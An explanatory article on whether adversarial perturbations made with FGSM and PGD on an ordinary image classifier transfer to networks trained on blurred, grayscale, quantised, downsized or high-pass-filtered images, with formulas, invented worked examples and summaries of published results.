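# Transfer of adversarial examples from an undefended network to networks trained on filtered images

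## What does it mean for an attack to transfer to a network trained on filtered images?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In images, the alteration, called a perturbation, is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels, often too weak for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported such images for every network it examined, and reported that a relatively large share of them also fooled other networks trained from scratch on a separate set of images. This effect, called transfer, matters for security because an attacker with no access to a network can attack it with a perturbation computed on a different one.

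Some defenders have tried to prevent the attack from transferring by filtering images. For example, they blur every training image or remove its colours, then train a network on the results. They pass every later image through the same filter before the network classifies it. How well the attack still works depends on the filter, the size of the perturbation and the method used to produce it.

Nearly all the evidence comes from four image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. SVHN contains colour photographs of house-number digits, each 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of the same size, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly receive them at 224 × 224 pixels.

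### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values x of an image and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. For a CIFAR-10 image, x is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, green and blue value.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, L(f(x), y), where y is the correct class. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, which has one entry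 per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases, and the attacker uses these rates to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

### FGSM and PGD

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. The common limit is the attack radius ε, which is the most that any pixel value may increase or decrease. Papers mostly give ε in multiples of 1/255, because an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The permitted images form a box around the original, called an L∞ ball.

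The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the whole allowance in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function turns every positive entry of the gradient into +1 and every negative entry into −1, so every pixel value changes by exactly ε and only the direction of each change depends on the network. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this is the most damaging perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to distinguish the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

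Deep networks are not linear, so a gradient measured at the original image can be out of date halfway through the step. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and measures the gradient afresh at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

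where α is the step size and Π is the projection. For a box the projection is simple. Any pixel value that has gone further than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and the others stay where they are. (Implementations also keep every value within the range that an image can hold.)

An invented image of two pixels is enough to carry out both attacks. Let a tiny network compute the score

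z = 30·x₁ + 50·|x₂ − 0.44| − 13.5

and answer "cat" when z is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image is x = (0.50, 0.50) and shows a cat. The network is right, with z = 15 + 3 − 13.5 = 4.5 and a loss of log(1 + e^(−z)) = 0.01. Take ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, so that both pixels must stay between 0.40 and 0.60.

The loss rises when z falls. At the original image, z increases with x₁ and, because 0.50 is above 0.44, also with x₂. The signs of the loss gradient are therefore (−1, −1), and FGSM moves to (0.40, 0.40). There z = 12 + 2 − 13.5 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, so the network still classifies the image as "cat". The single long step moved x₂ past 0.44, where z is lowest, to a point where z is higher again.

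PGD, started from the same image, goes as follows.

| Step | Signs of the loss gradient | Before projection | After projection | z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0.50, 0.50) | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | (−1, −1) | (0.46, 0.46) | (0.46, 0.46) | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | (0.42, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.42) | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | (−1, +1) | (0.38, 0.46) | (0.40, 0.46) | −0.5 | 0.97 |

In the third step, the gradient for x₂ has changed sign, so the attack moves x₂ in the opposite direction. The same step would take x₁ to 0.38, outside the box, so the projection returns it to 0.40. Now z is negative and the network classifies the input as "dog". The final perturbation is (−0.10, −0.04).

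The name PGD covers several procedures. Mądry and colleagues start each run at a random point in the box. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) starts from the original image and changes each value by 1 out of 255 per step, a variant it calls the basic iterative method. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) takes 40 steps of 0.01 inside a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03). *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026), a review, uses ten steps of 1.6/255 and a radius of 16/255. Two results "under PGD" may therefore come from attacks of different strength, even at the same radius.

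### From the source network to the filtered network

In the transfer setting there are two networks. The source network has been through ordinary training on unfiltered images, and the attacker has full access to it, weights and gradients included. The filtered network belongs to the defender, who trained it on images that had passed through a filter ζ and who applies the same filter to every image at test time. The attack then runs like this:

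1. The attacker computes a perturbation δ on the source network, by FGSM or PGD, and adds it to the image.
2. The defender's system receives x + δ and applies the filter, which gives ζ(x + δ).
3. The filtered network classifies the result.

The attacker never uses the filter or the filtered network. Recent papers, such as the review by Wang and colleagues, call the source network the surrogate and the target the victim, and count this as a black-box attack.

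The perturbation at the filtered network's input is ζ(x + δ) − ζ(x), the difference that remains after filtering, rather than δ. In the two-pixel example, suppose the filter replaces both pixels with their average, a crude blur. The original (0.50, 0.50) stays the same, while the PGD image (0.40, 0.46) becomes (0.43, 0.43), so filtering changes the perturbation from (−0.10, −0.04) to (−0.07, −0.07). The FGSM perturbation (−0.10, −0.10) is unchanged. Whether the filtered network errs on either image also depends on which patterns it learned from blurred images and how far the source network relies on the same patterns.

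Two papers ran this experiment with the filters at issue here. In *Ensemble Defense with Data Diversity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a ResNet18, a common mid-sized network, trained on the original CIFAR-10 images, and tested the adversarial examples on networks trained on filtered versions of the same data. Their printed FGSM and PGD formulas have a minus sign, which would lower an ordinary training loss, but this is probably a matter of notation because they ran the attacks from a standard software library. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of test for low-pass and high-pass filters on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and added the filter as a layer in front of each retrained network.

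Two other experiments look much like this one, and papers on filtering defences often report them side by side.

| Experiment | The defended network's training images | Filter at test time | Gradient the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering at test time only | Unfiltered | Yes | That of the same network, without the filter |
| Transfer to a filtered network | Filtered | Yes | That of a separate source network |
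| Direct attack on a filtered network | Filtered | Yes | That of the filtered network, through the filter where possible |

Filtering images only at test time needs no new training. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested this defence on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18. The attacks nearly always succeeded on untransformed images. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops of each attacked image raised accuracy to 40–60%. Rebuilding each image from parts of itself, or from patches of clean images, raised it to 30–40%. The network's accuracy on clean images was 76%.

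Such figures mix two effects. A filter may weaken the perturbation, but it also produces images unlike those the network was trained on, which causes other errors. The second effect can outweigh the first. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) added a Gaussian blur at test time to CIFAR-10 defences trained without it, which made them less robust. That result is therefore not evidence about a network trained on blurred images. Guo and colleagues treated the two cases separately, as did Bernhard and colleagues, who measured an ordinary network on filtered images and then networks retrained on them.

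The direct attack, in the table's last row, gives the attacker the filtered network's own gradient. The attacker can use it to look for perturbations that survive the filter, so a network that withstands transferred attacks may still fail against a direct one. Mądry and colleagues measured the gap between the two kinds of attack on networks without filters, which they had trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest direct attack and more than 64% against transferred ones; for MNIST the figures were 89% and more than 95%. The size of the gap may differ for filtered networks, but direct attacks would still be expected to lower accuracy more, so a good score under transfer does not establish robustness in general.

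### The five filters

Li and colleagues compared five filters, and their definitions serve as the reference here.

- A low-pass filter splits the image into coarse and fine patterns by a Fourier transform, keeps the coarse ones and fades out the fine ones, which leaves a blurred image.
- A high-pass filter does the reverse and leaves mostly edges, texture and noise.
- A grayscale filter replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with a single brightness value, a weighted sum of the three.
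- Colour quantisation redraws the image with a small palette, for instance 16 colours, chosen to suit that image.
- Downsizing shrinks the image to fewer pixels, each of which blends neighbouring pixels of the original.

The term "low-pass filter" can refer to different operations. Li and colleagues use a bell-shaped mask that fades out fine patterns gradually, whereas Bernhard and colleagues keep only the part of the Fourier transform inside a square. Bernhard and colleagues also vary the size of the square, which produces a series of filters from mild to severe.

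### Two measures of transfer

Accuracy under transfer is the share of adversarial examples made for the source network that the network trained on filtered images classifies correctly. High accuracy means weak transfer. Both 2021 papers report this measure, which is easy to compute and is what a person running the system would want to know.

The filtered network's error rate on adversarial examples includes errors it would have made without an attack. Filters discard information, which usually lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) by a different amount for each filter. The transfer rate is meant to count only errors caused by the attack. It is the share of adversarial examples fooling the source network that also fool the filtered one.

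Authors differ over what it means to "fool" a network. Kurakin and colleagues take images that the source network classifies correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and count how many of the altered images the target misclassifies, whether or not it classified the clean versions correctly. Ravikumar and colleagues count only images that both networks classify correctly when clean. Otherwise, a more accurate network would look more vulnerable simply because it has more correctly classified images for an attack to spoil. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) report accuracy, but only on 100 ImageNet images chosen because all five of their networks classify them correctly.

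The choice of measure can change a result considerably. Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between two copies of the same ImageNet network, a source and a target, trained from different random starting weights. They used an iterative attack that pushes an image towards the class to which the source assigns the lowest probability. The target misclassified 32% of all altered images, but the transfer rate was 13%. Networks of this design misclassify roughly 22% of clean images, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

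The two measures can even rank filters differently by how well they protect. Suppose two filtered networks, P and Q, are tested on the same 1,000 images. The source network classifies every image correctly when clean and misclassifies every one after the attack. Any image that P or Q misclassifies when clean is still misclassified by that network after the attack. All the numbers below are invented.

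| | Filter P | Filter Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy under transfer | 60% | 55% |
| Images right when clean, wrong after the attack | 300 of 900 | 150 of 700 |
| Transfer rate, on images both networks classify correctly when clean | 33% | 21% |
| Accuracy under random noise of the same size | 88% | 58% |

P is the better filter by accuracy under transfer (60% against 55% for Q), but Q is better by the stricter transfer rate of Ravikumar and colleagues (21% against 33% for P). The transfer rate of Kurakin and colleagues equals the error rate on these images, so P is better by that measure too (40% against 45% for Q). P is the better choice for a user of the system because it gives more correct answers both with and without an attack. The stricter transfer rate is more suitable for judging whether the perturbation keeps its effect through the filter. The fall from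 clean accuracy, which is 30 points for P and 15 for Q, is a rougher alternative.

### The noise control

Even the stricter transfer rate doesn't show why a filtered network misclassifies an altered image. The perturbation may point in a direction that misleads both networks, or the filtered network may be fragile and fail merely because the image is no longer clean. Only the first case is transfer in any interesting sense. A control can distinguish the two cases by shifting every pixel value by +ε or −ε at random, applying the same filter, and measuring the accuracy again. This noise is exactly as large as an FGSM perturbation but is unrelated to any network's gradient.

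An FGSM perturbation affects an ordinary network far more than random noise of the same size, and a linear classifier shows why. If the classifier has n inputs with weights of average size m, an FGSM perturbation of size ε shifts its score by ε·m·n, because the changes to the pixels all move the score in the same direction. The effects of random changes mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, and when all the weights are equal in size the typical shift is only ε·m·√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, FGSM therefore shifts the score about 55 times as much as noise of the same size. This ratio is calculated for an idealised classifier, but experiments also find that FGSM-style perturbations do more damage than noise. Kurakin and colleagues, summing up earlier work, note that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than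 noisy images, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation.

A filtered network may be less steady than that, so the control has to be run. In the invented table, noise alone accounts for 2 of the 30 points P loses and 12 of the 15 points Q loses. The network behind Q is sensitive to nearly any disturbance of this size, and very little of its loss has to do with the source network's gradient. Without the last row, we would attribute all 15 points to transfer.

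The filter also complicates the random-noise control. A blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it cancels much of the random noise but leaves a perturbation almost intact if its neighbouring pixels move together. In the two-pixel example, averaging reduces the noise (+0.10, −0.10) to zero. Noise that matches the perturbation in size before filtering can therefore be much smaller afterwards, so a careful experimenter would report the size of both after filtering. Li and colleagues pass random noise through their filters to measure how strongly each one responds to a disturbance, but they don't report the filtered networks' accuracy under noise. Their transfer results therefore include any errors that plain noise would have caused.

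## Why does a perturbation made for one network fool another trained on transformed images?

An attack can transfer only if both networks respond to some of the same pixel changes. Networks with different starting weights, and even different designs, often do, because they learn the same task from similar images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early version of this explanation. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they argued that different networks learn similar functions, so transfer depends mainly on the direction of the perturbation.

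Later work looked for an explanation in similarities between the networks' training data, their gradients and the positions of their decision boundaries. These explanations are compatible, because shared patterns in the data would explain why two networks have similar gradients, and networks with similar gradients near an image will often change their predictions in similar places.

### Shared patterns in the data

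Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to the training images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

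E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, so small perturbations can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so networks learn non-robust features along with robust ones. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses them in one network will then reverse them in the other.

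To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It reached 63.3% accuracy when they chose the new classes at random and 43.7% when they gave all images from the same original class the same new label. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%.

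The 43.7% accuracy is the stronger evidence. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of a training image always went with the wrong label, so a network that relied on that content would have done badly in the test. The useful signal must therefore have come from the perturbations. In the random version, a little of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the perturbed images, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

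Ilyas and colleagues then connected this result to transfer by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The better a design scored on the ordinary test images, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that design. A correlation over five designs is weak evidence by itself, but an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, which they cite, gives it some support. He deliberately built perturbations that did not transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them. His result also shows that some adversarial examples do not depend on non-robust features.

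*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions this account by examining the same features outside supervised learning, for example in self-supervised training, which uses no labels. It accepts that the account explains transfer well, however, and both networks in the filtering experiments are supervised classifiers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) still build a defence on the idea in *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability*. They alter the weaker frequency components of the training images differently for each of several networks, so that the networks learn different non-robust features.

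A filter limits the features a network can learn. Any pattern in a filtered image was computed from the original image, so the source network could have learned it too. The source network may also use patterns that the filter removes. The attack can transfer only through features that survive the filter and that both networks have learned.

### Aligned gradients and smooth losses

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use the gradients of the two networks to estimate how strongly a given attack will transfer, which the account in terms of features can't do. Let s and t be the loss gradients of the source and target networks at the same image. A small perturbation δ changes the target's loss by about t·δ, which is the sum over all pixels of each pixel's change times the matching entry of t.

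Suppose the attacker may use any perturbation whose Euclidean length is at most ε. The best choice on the source network is ε·s/‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of s. The target's loss then rises by about

ε · ‖t‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the target would achieve ε·‖t‖, so cos θ is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that transfers. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For FGSM, which limits each pixel separately, the rise is ε·(sign(s)·t), and the most that a direct attack could achieve is ε times the sum of the absolute values in t.

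Demontis and colleagues tested this on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9, with classifiers ranging from linear ones to small neural networks. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the source on a separate 5,900. In source-target pairs with better-aligned gradients, transferred attacks caused more errors relative to direct attacks, and the correlation was statistically significant. A second test on Android malware gave similar results. However, both tasks have only two classes, and the networks are far smaller than those used for photographs.

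The estimate assumes that the gradient changes little along the perturbation. If the source network's loss is jagged, an attack may climb to a local peak that doesn't exist in other networks. Demontis and colleagues found that more strongly regularised classifiers, whose training penalises large weights or otherwise limits complexity, had more stable losses and made better sources. Their attacks transferred about as well when the source had only a fifth of the training data. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) also reports that local roughness in the loss harms transfer, and proposes averaging the gradient over nearby points before each step.

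A smoother source network does not always produce attacks that transfer better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that training source networks on weak adversarial examples improved transfer, while training on strong ones reduced it again. According to the paper, light adversarial training quickly makes the loss smoother and only slightly reduces the similarity between the source's gradients and those of ordinary networks. With stronger training, the loss gets little smoother, but the gradients continue to become less similar.

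Differences in network design can also reduce transfer. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, GRA, one of the strongest gradient-based attacks, used a ResNet-50 to perturb ImageNet images. A VGG-16, also a convolutional network, misclassified 84.6% of these images, but a vision transformer, which has a very different structure, misclassified only 46.3%. Poorer gradient alignment is a plausible reason, though these figures don't test it.

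### Nearby decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network's prediction changes from one class to another. An attack transfers when the perturbation moves the image across both networks' decision boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far apart these boundaries are.

When MNIST images were moved in the direction of an adversarial perturbation, the source network's prediction changed after an average distance of 1.64. Along the same line, the decision boundary of a second, undefended network was on average only 0.32 from the first network's boundary. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had been trained on adversarial examples. A perturbation of length 2.27 would therefore typically be enough to fool both networks, and the attack used a length of 5, which changes each pixel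 by about 0.18 if spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The boundaries were also close together along lines towards images of other classes and along random lines, so the similarity isn't limited to directions chosen by an attacker.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular directions lead to a misclassification. Assume the loss is roughly linear and a perturbation succeeds when it raises the loss by at least a fraction α of what a perturbation of the same length along the gradient would. The maximum number of such directions is then 1/α², rounded down, or the number of pixel values if that is smaller. For example, if a perturbation is five times as long as it would need to be along the gradient, α is 1/5 and up to 25 perpendicular directions succeed.

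For one pair of fully connected networks on MNIST, an average of 44 directions per image fooled the first network (the source), and 25 of them also fooled the second (the target). Random perturbations drawn from the space that these directions span fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. Convolutional networks, which are closer to those used on photographs, shared far fewer directions. An average of 15 fooled the source and about 2 of them transferred, although random draws from the space still fooled the target in 63% of cases. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the boundary lies farther away as an adversarial subspace gains dimensions, with most of the increase in the first few. The extra directions are therefore less useful to an attacker limited to small perturbations.

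Adversarial examples can fail to transfer even between two vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier.

### Why transfer can be stronger in one direction

Attacks often transfer well from network A to network B but poorly from B to A. Ravikumar and colleagues cite this as an objection to the boundary account, since two boundaries are equally close whichever network the attacker starts from. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 306 source–target pairs from 18 ImageNet networks. Adversarial examples transferred very well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2, but not well from Inception-v2 to VGG.

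Part of the asymmetry can come from the attack. Ravikumar and colleagues trained VGG11 networks on CIFAR-10 with two common optimisers, SGD and Adam. They attacked them with the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a small perturbation that fools the source network with a chosen confidence. Examples made on the SGD network fooled the Adam network in 86% of cases, while those made on the Adam network fooled the SGD network in 5%. But C&W doesn't fix the perturbation's size, and in their tests between networks trained with the same optimiser, the average length was 1.19 on SGD networks and 0.37 on Adam networks. With PGD, which held the radius at 8/255 for both, the transfer rates were 78% and 64%, so unequal perturbation size probably caused most of the C&W gap. The PGD comparison is also imperfect, because PGD fooled the Adam source network on far fewer images.

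The gradient formula also allows attacks to transfer better in one direction than the other. The angle between two gradients is the same in both directions, but the loss increase also depends on the length of the target's gradient. Suppose cos θ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, and the gradients of A and B have lengths 4 and 1. An attack from A raises B's loss by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while an attack from B raises A's loss by 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Whether 0.20 is enough to change A's prediction depends on how far the image is from A's decision boundary. A network can have a long gradient just because all its scores are large, so Demontis and colleagues compare gradient lengths only between models trained with the same algorithm.

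Close boundaries don't rule out asymmetry either. Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between boundaries along a line computed from the source network. A line computed from network B would be different, and the gap along it may be wider.

### What a linear filter does to the attack

A filter is easy to add to the formula of Demontis and colleagues, which does not include one. Many filters are linear, which means that each output value is a fixed weighted sum of the input values. Examples are Fourier low-pass and high-pass filters, conversion to grayscale, and downsizing by averaging. Such a filter can be written as a matrix W, and the filtered network receives Wx instead of x. Colour quantisation is not linear, because its palette changes from image to image.

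Let ℓ be the filtered network's loss and g the gradient of that loss at the filtered image Wx. After the attack, the network receives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, and so

ℓ(Wx + Wδ) ≈ ℓ(Wx) + g·Wδ.

The loss changes by about g·Wδ, which can also be written as

‖g‖ · ‖Wδ‖ · cos φ,

where φ is the angle between g and the filtered perturbation. The length ‖Wδ‖ shows how much of the perturbation survives the filter. The other two factors depend on what the network learned from filtered images: how sensitive it is overall, and whether the surviving perturbation points in a direction to which it is sensitive. If any factor is close to zero, the attack has little effect.

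We can see this by comparing the two-pixel averaging filter used earlier with a differencing filter, which subtracts the mean from each pixel. As an invented example, suppose the network trained on averaged images has the gradient g = (3, 1), and the network trained on differenced images has g = (2, −2).

| Perturbation | After averaging | Loss change, averaging network | After differencing | Loss change, differencing network |
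|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, −ε) | (0, 0) | 0 | (ε, −ε) | 4ε |
| (ε, ε) | (ε, ε) | 4ε | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (ε, 0) | (ε/2, ε/2) | 2ε | (ε/2, −ε/2) | 2ε |

Averaging and differencing each keep exactly what the other removes. The perturbation (ε, 0) is an equal mix of (ε, ε), which averaging keeps, and (ε, −ε), which differencing keeps, so half of it passes through each filter.

A perturbation that survives the filter doesn't necessarily fool the network trained on filtered images. If the averaging network had learned to rely mostly on other parts of the image, its gradient at these two pixels might be (0.1, 0.1). The perturbation (ε, ε) would still pass through the filter unchanged, but it would raise the loss by only 0.2ε, a twentieth as much as before.

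The perturbation's length after filtering can also be a misleading measure of the attack's strength, because a retrained network adapts to the filter. For example, a filter that halves the contrast of every image also halves the perturbation. But if the network learned first-layer weights twice as large, its gradient would be twice as long, and g·Wδ would be the same as without the filter. A filter weakens the attack only if it shrinks the perturbation more than it shrinks the patterns the network uses to classify images.

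The same product can be written as (Wᵀg)·δ, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The vector Wᵀg is the filtered network's gradient with respect to the unfiltered pixels. A transferred FGSM attack uses the source gradient s instead of Wᵀg and raises the loss by ε·(sign(s)·Wᵀg). A direct attack uses sign(Wᵀg), which gives the largest possible increase in this approximation.

Like the formula without a filter, this estimate is reliable only for small perturbations. For larger ones it can be wrong in either direction.

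### Flipped, rotated and shifted digits

If it matters whether a perturbation survives the transformation, a transformation that only rearranges pixels should give little protection. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) provides a test. Liao and colleagues trained 15 small convolutional networks on MNIST, one on the original digits and the others on digits that were flipped (3 networks), rotated by a multiple of 90° (3) or shifted (8). Each network received images transformed in the same way as its training data. The researchers then made adversarial examples for each network and recorded how many of those that fooled it also fooled each of the others.

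The table gives results for attacks made on the network trained on original digits. FGSM and PGD used a radius of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. DeepFool and C&W search for a small perturbation that just fools that network. The averages for flips, rotations and shifts weight each published rate equally.

| Attack | Examples that fooled the source | Transfer to flip networks | Transfer to rotation networks | Transfer to shift networks | Average over all 14 |
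|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3,538 | 53.0% | 46.6% | 49.3% | 49.53% |
| PGD | 4,971 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 63.7% | 65.88% |
| C&W | 2,303 | 7.2% | 6.6% | 8.8% | 7.97% |
| DeepFool | 4,844 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.31% |

About half of the FGSM examples and two thirds of the PGD examples fooled networks that had never been trained on a digit in its original position. The pattern was general: across all 15 sources, PGD examples fooled the other networks 59.71% of the time. (The paper's prose gives some wrong averages. For networks trained on digits shifted to the top left and the bottom left, it reports PGD averages of 76.18% and 34.59%, but the table has 76.84% and 53.19%.)

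The low transfer rates for C&W and DeepFool fit the boundary account. These attacks stop soon after the image crosses the source network's boundary, and the target network's boundary is usually a little farther on. Ravikumar and colleagues varied how far past the source's boundary C&W pushed the image, using pairs of ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting point. When they required C&W to fool the source with high confidence, the average perturbation length grew from 0.18 to 0.99, and the transfer rate rose from 4% to 83%.

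Transfer was asymmetric here too, although the PGD radius was the same throughout. Examples made on the original network fooled the network trained on digits shifted to the top left 48.78% of the time, and the reverse rate was 70.71%.

The experiment has no second network trained on the original digits, so we can't tell how much transfer the flips, rotations and shifts prevented, if any. It also has no control to test whether random noise would cause similar errors, which matters because a radius of 0.3 is enough to move a black pixel almost a third of the way to white.

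### Invertible and information-losing transformations

A flip removes no information, because a second flip restores the image exactly. For any network f that classifies original images, there is a matching network that undoes the flip and then applies f, so its predictions on flipped images are the same as f's on the originals. Every feature of the original data, robust or not, is still available for training.

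The first-order formula gives the same result. A flip or a 90° rotation only moves pixel values to new positions, so Wδ has the same length as δ. If the retrained network were an exact flipped or rotated copy of the source, its gradient would be the source gradient with its entries moved in the same way, g = Ws. Then g·Wδ would equal s·δ, the full effect of the attack on the source, because both vectors would be rearranged identically. Real networks start from different random weights and don't end up as exact copies, so some of the effect is lost, as it is between any two separately trained networks.

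A shift is invertible if pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other, or if only blank margin is lost. MNIST digits have blank margins, so a small shift can keep the whole digit but push part of the perturbation off the edge.

A transformation that loses information gives the same output for some different images. For example, averaging two pixels turns both (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.5), and no later network can recover the difference. If the filter W removes the perturbation δ completely (Wδ = 0), δ has no effect on any network behind the filter, however that network was trained. The filter will often remove part of a perturbation made on an ordinary network, because that network can rely on patterns the filter discards. The rest of the perturbation passes through and may be enough to fool the filtered network.

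Strict invertibility is not quite the right test for a filter, because a filter that could be undone in exact arithmetic can still remove most of what a network would learn from some patterns. The bell-shaped low-pass mask of Li and colleagues never falls exactly to zero, but in practice it can make the finest patterns too faint for a network to learn much from them. It shrinks the matching part of the perturbation just as much. The halved-contrast filter doesn't cause this loss, because it leaves the relative strength of the patterns unchanged.

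Even a mild loss of detail can reduce transfer. Su and colleagues found that resizing adversarial examples to fit another network's input could reduce it greatly, so they cropped the images or added a border instead.

Liao and colleagues classed 58 of their 72 transformations as irreversible, including blurs, colour quantisation and image compression. They left these out of the table of transfer rates because an attacker can't carry a perturbation computed on an irreversibly transformed image back to the original. That problem doesn't arise when the perturbation is computed on the network trained on original images, which is the case that matters for filtered networks.

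## Which filters preserved the transfer when five were compared side by side?

Li and colleagues compared five filters in 2021 and found that the protection they gave varied widely. Networks trained on blurred, downsized or 16-colour images still classified more than half of the images correctly under the largest FGSM attack. Networks trained on grayscale or high-pass images did worse under FGSM than the source network, even though the attack used the source network's gradient.

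### The networks and the filters

Li and colleagues trained one ResNet18 on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 training images and, for each filter, another on a filtered copy of those images. They describe a single network design and training schedule, so any differences between the networks should come from the filters and from chance variation between training runs.

They set the filters as follows:

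- The low-pass and high-pass filters used bell-shaped (Gaussian) masks, whose widths the paper does not give.
- The grayscale filter used the brightness formula of the television standard BT.601, which adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue.
- Colour quantisation reduced each image to 16 colours with an octree. This method divides the cube of all possible colours into eight smaller cubes, divides those in turn, and merges cubes when the image has more colours than the limit allows.
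- Downsizing used bilinear interpolation to shrink each image from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the original number.

### Which kind of PGD?

Li and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD at radii of 5, 10, 15 and 20/255. They do not state which norm limited the PGD perturbations, and their formulas cover several. Under the L∞ norm, a radius of 20/255 lets each of the 3,072 pixel values change by up to 20/255. Under the L2 norm, which limits Euclidean length, a perturbation of the same radius spread evenly across the pixel values could change each by only 0.36/255.

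They almost certainly used L∞. Their attacks came from Foolbox, a software library where "PGD" means the L∞ version and the Euclidean version has a separate name. They also plot PGD over the same radii as FGSM, which is an L∞ attack. PGD brought the source network's accuracy close to zero, and a Euclidean length of 20/255, or about 0.08, would probably be too small to do that, since C&W perturbations that only just fooled a ResNet18 had an average length of 0.18 in the tests by Ravikumar and colleagues.

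The number of steps is less certain. By default, Foolbox takes 40 steps, each one-thirtieth of the radius, from a random starting point. The paper's formula starts from the original image, but the paper later mentions a random start.

### The results

The paper presents the results as curves and states only a few exact values. The table gives what its text establishes.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
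|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | Above the source network; over 50% at 20/255 | Above 62.39% |
| 16 colours | Above the source network; over 50% at 20/255 | Above 62.39% |
| Downsizing | Above the source network; over 50% at 20/255 | 62.39% |
| Grayscale | Below the source network from 10/255 upwards | Described as vulnerable |
| High-pass | Below the source network from 10/255 upwards | Described as vulnerable |
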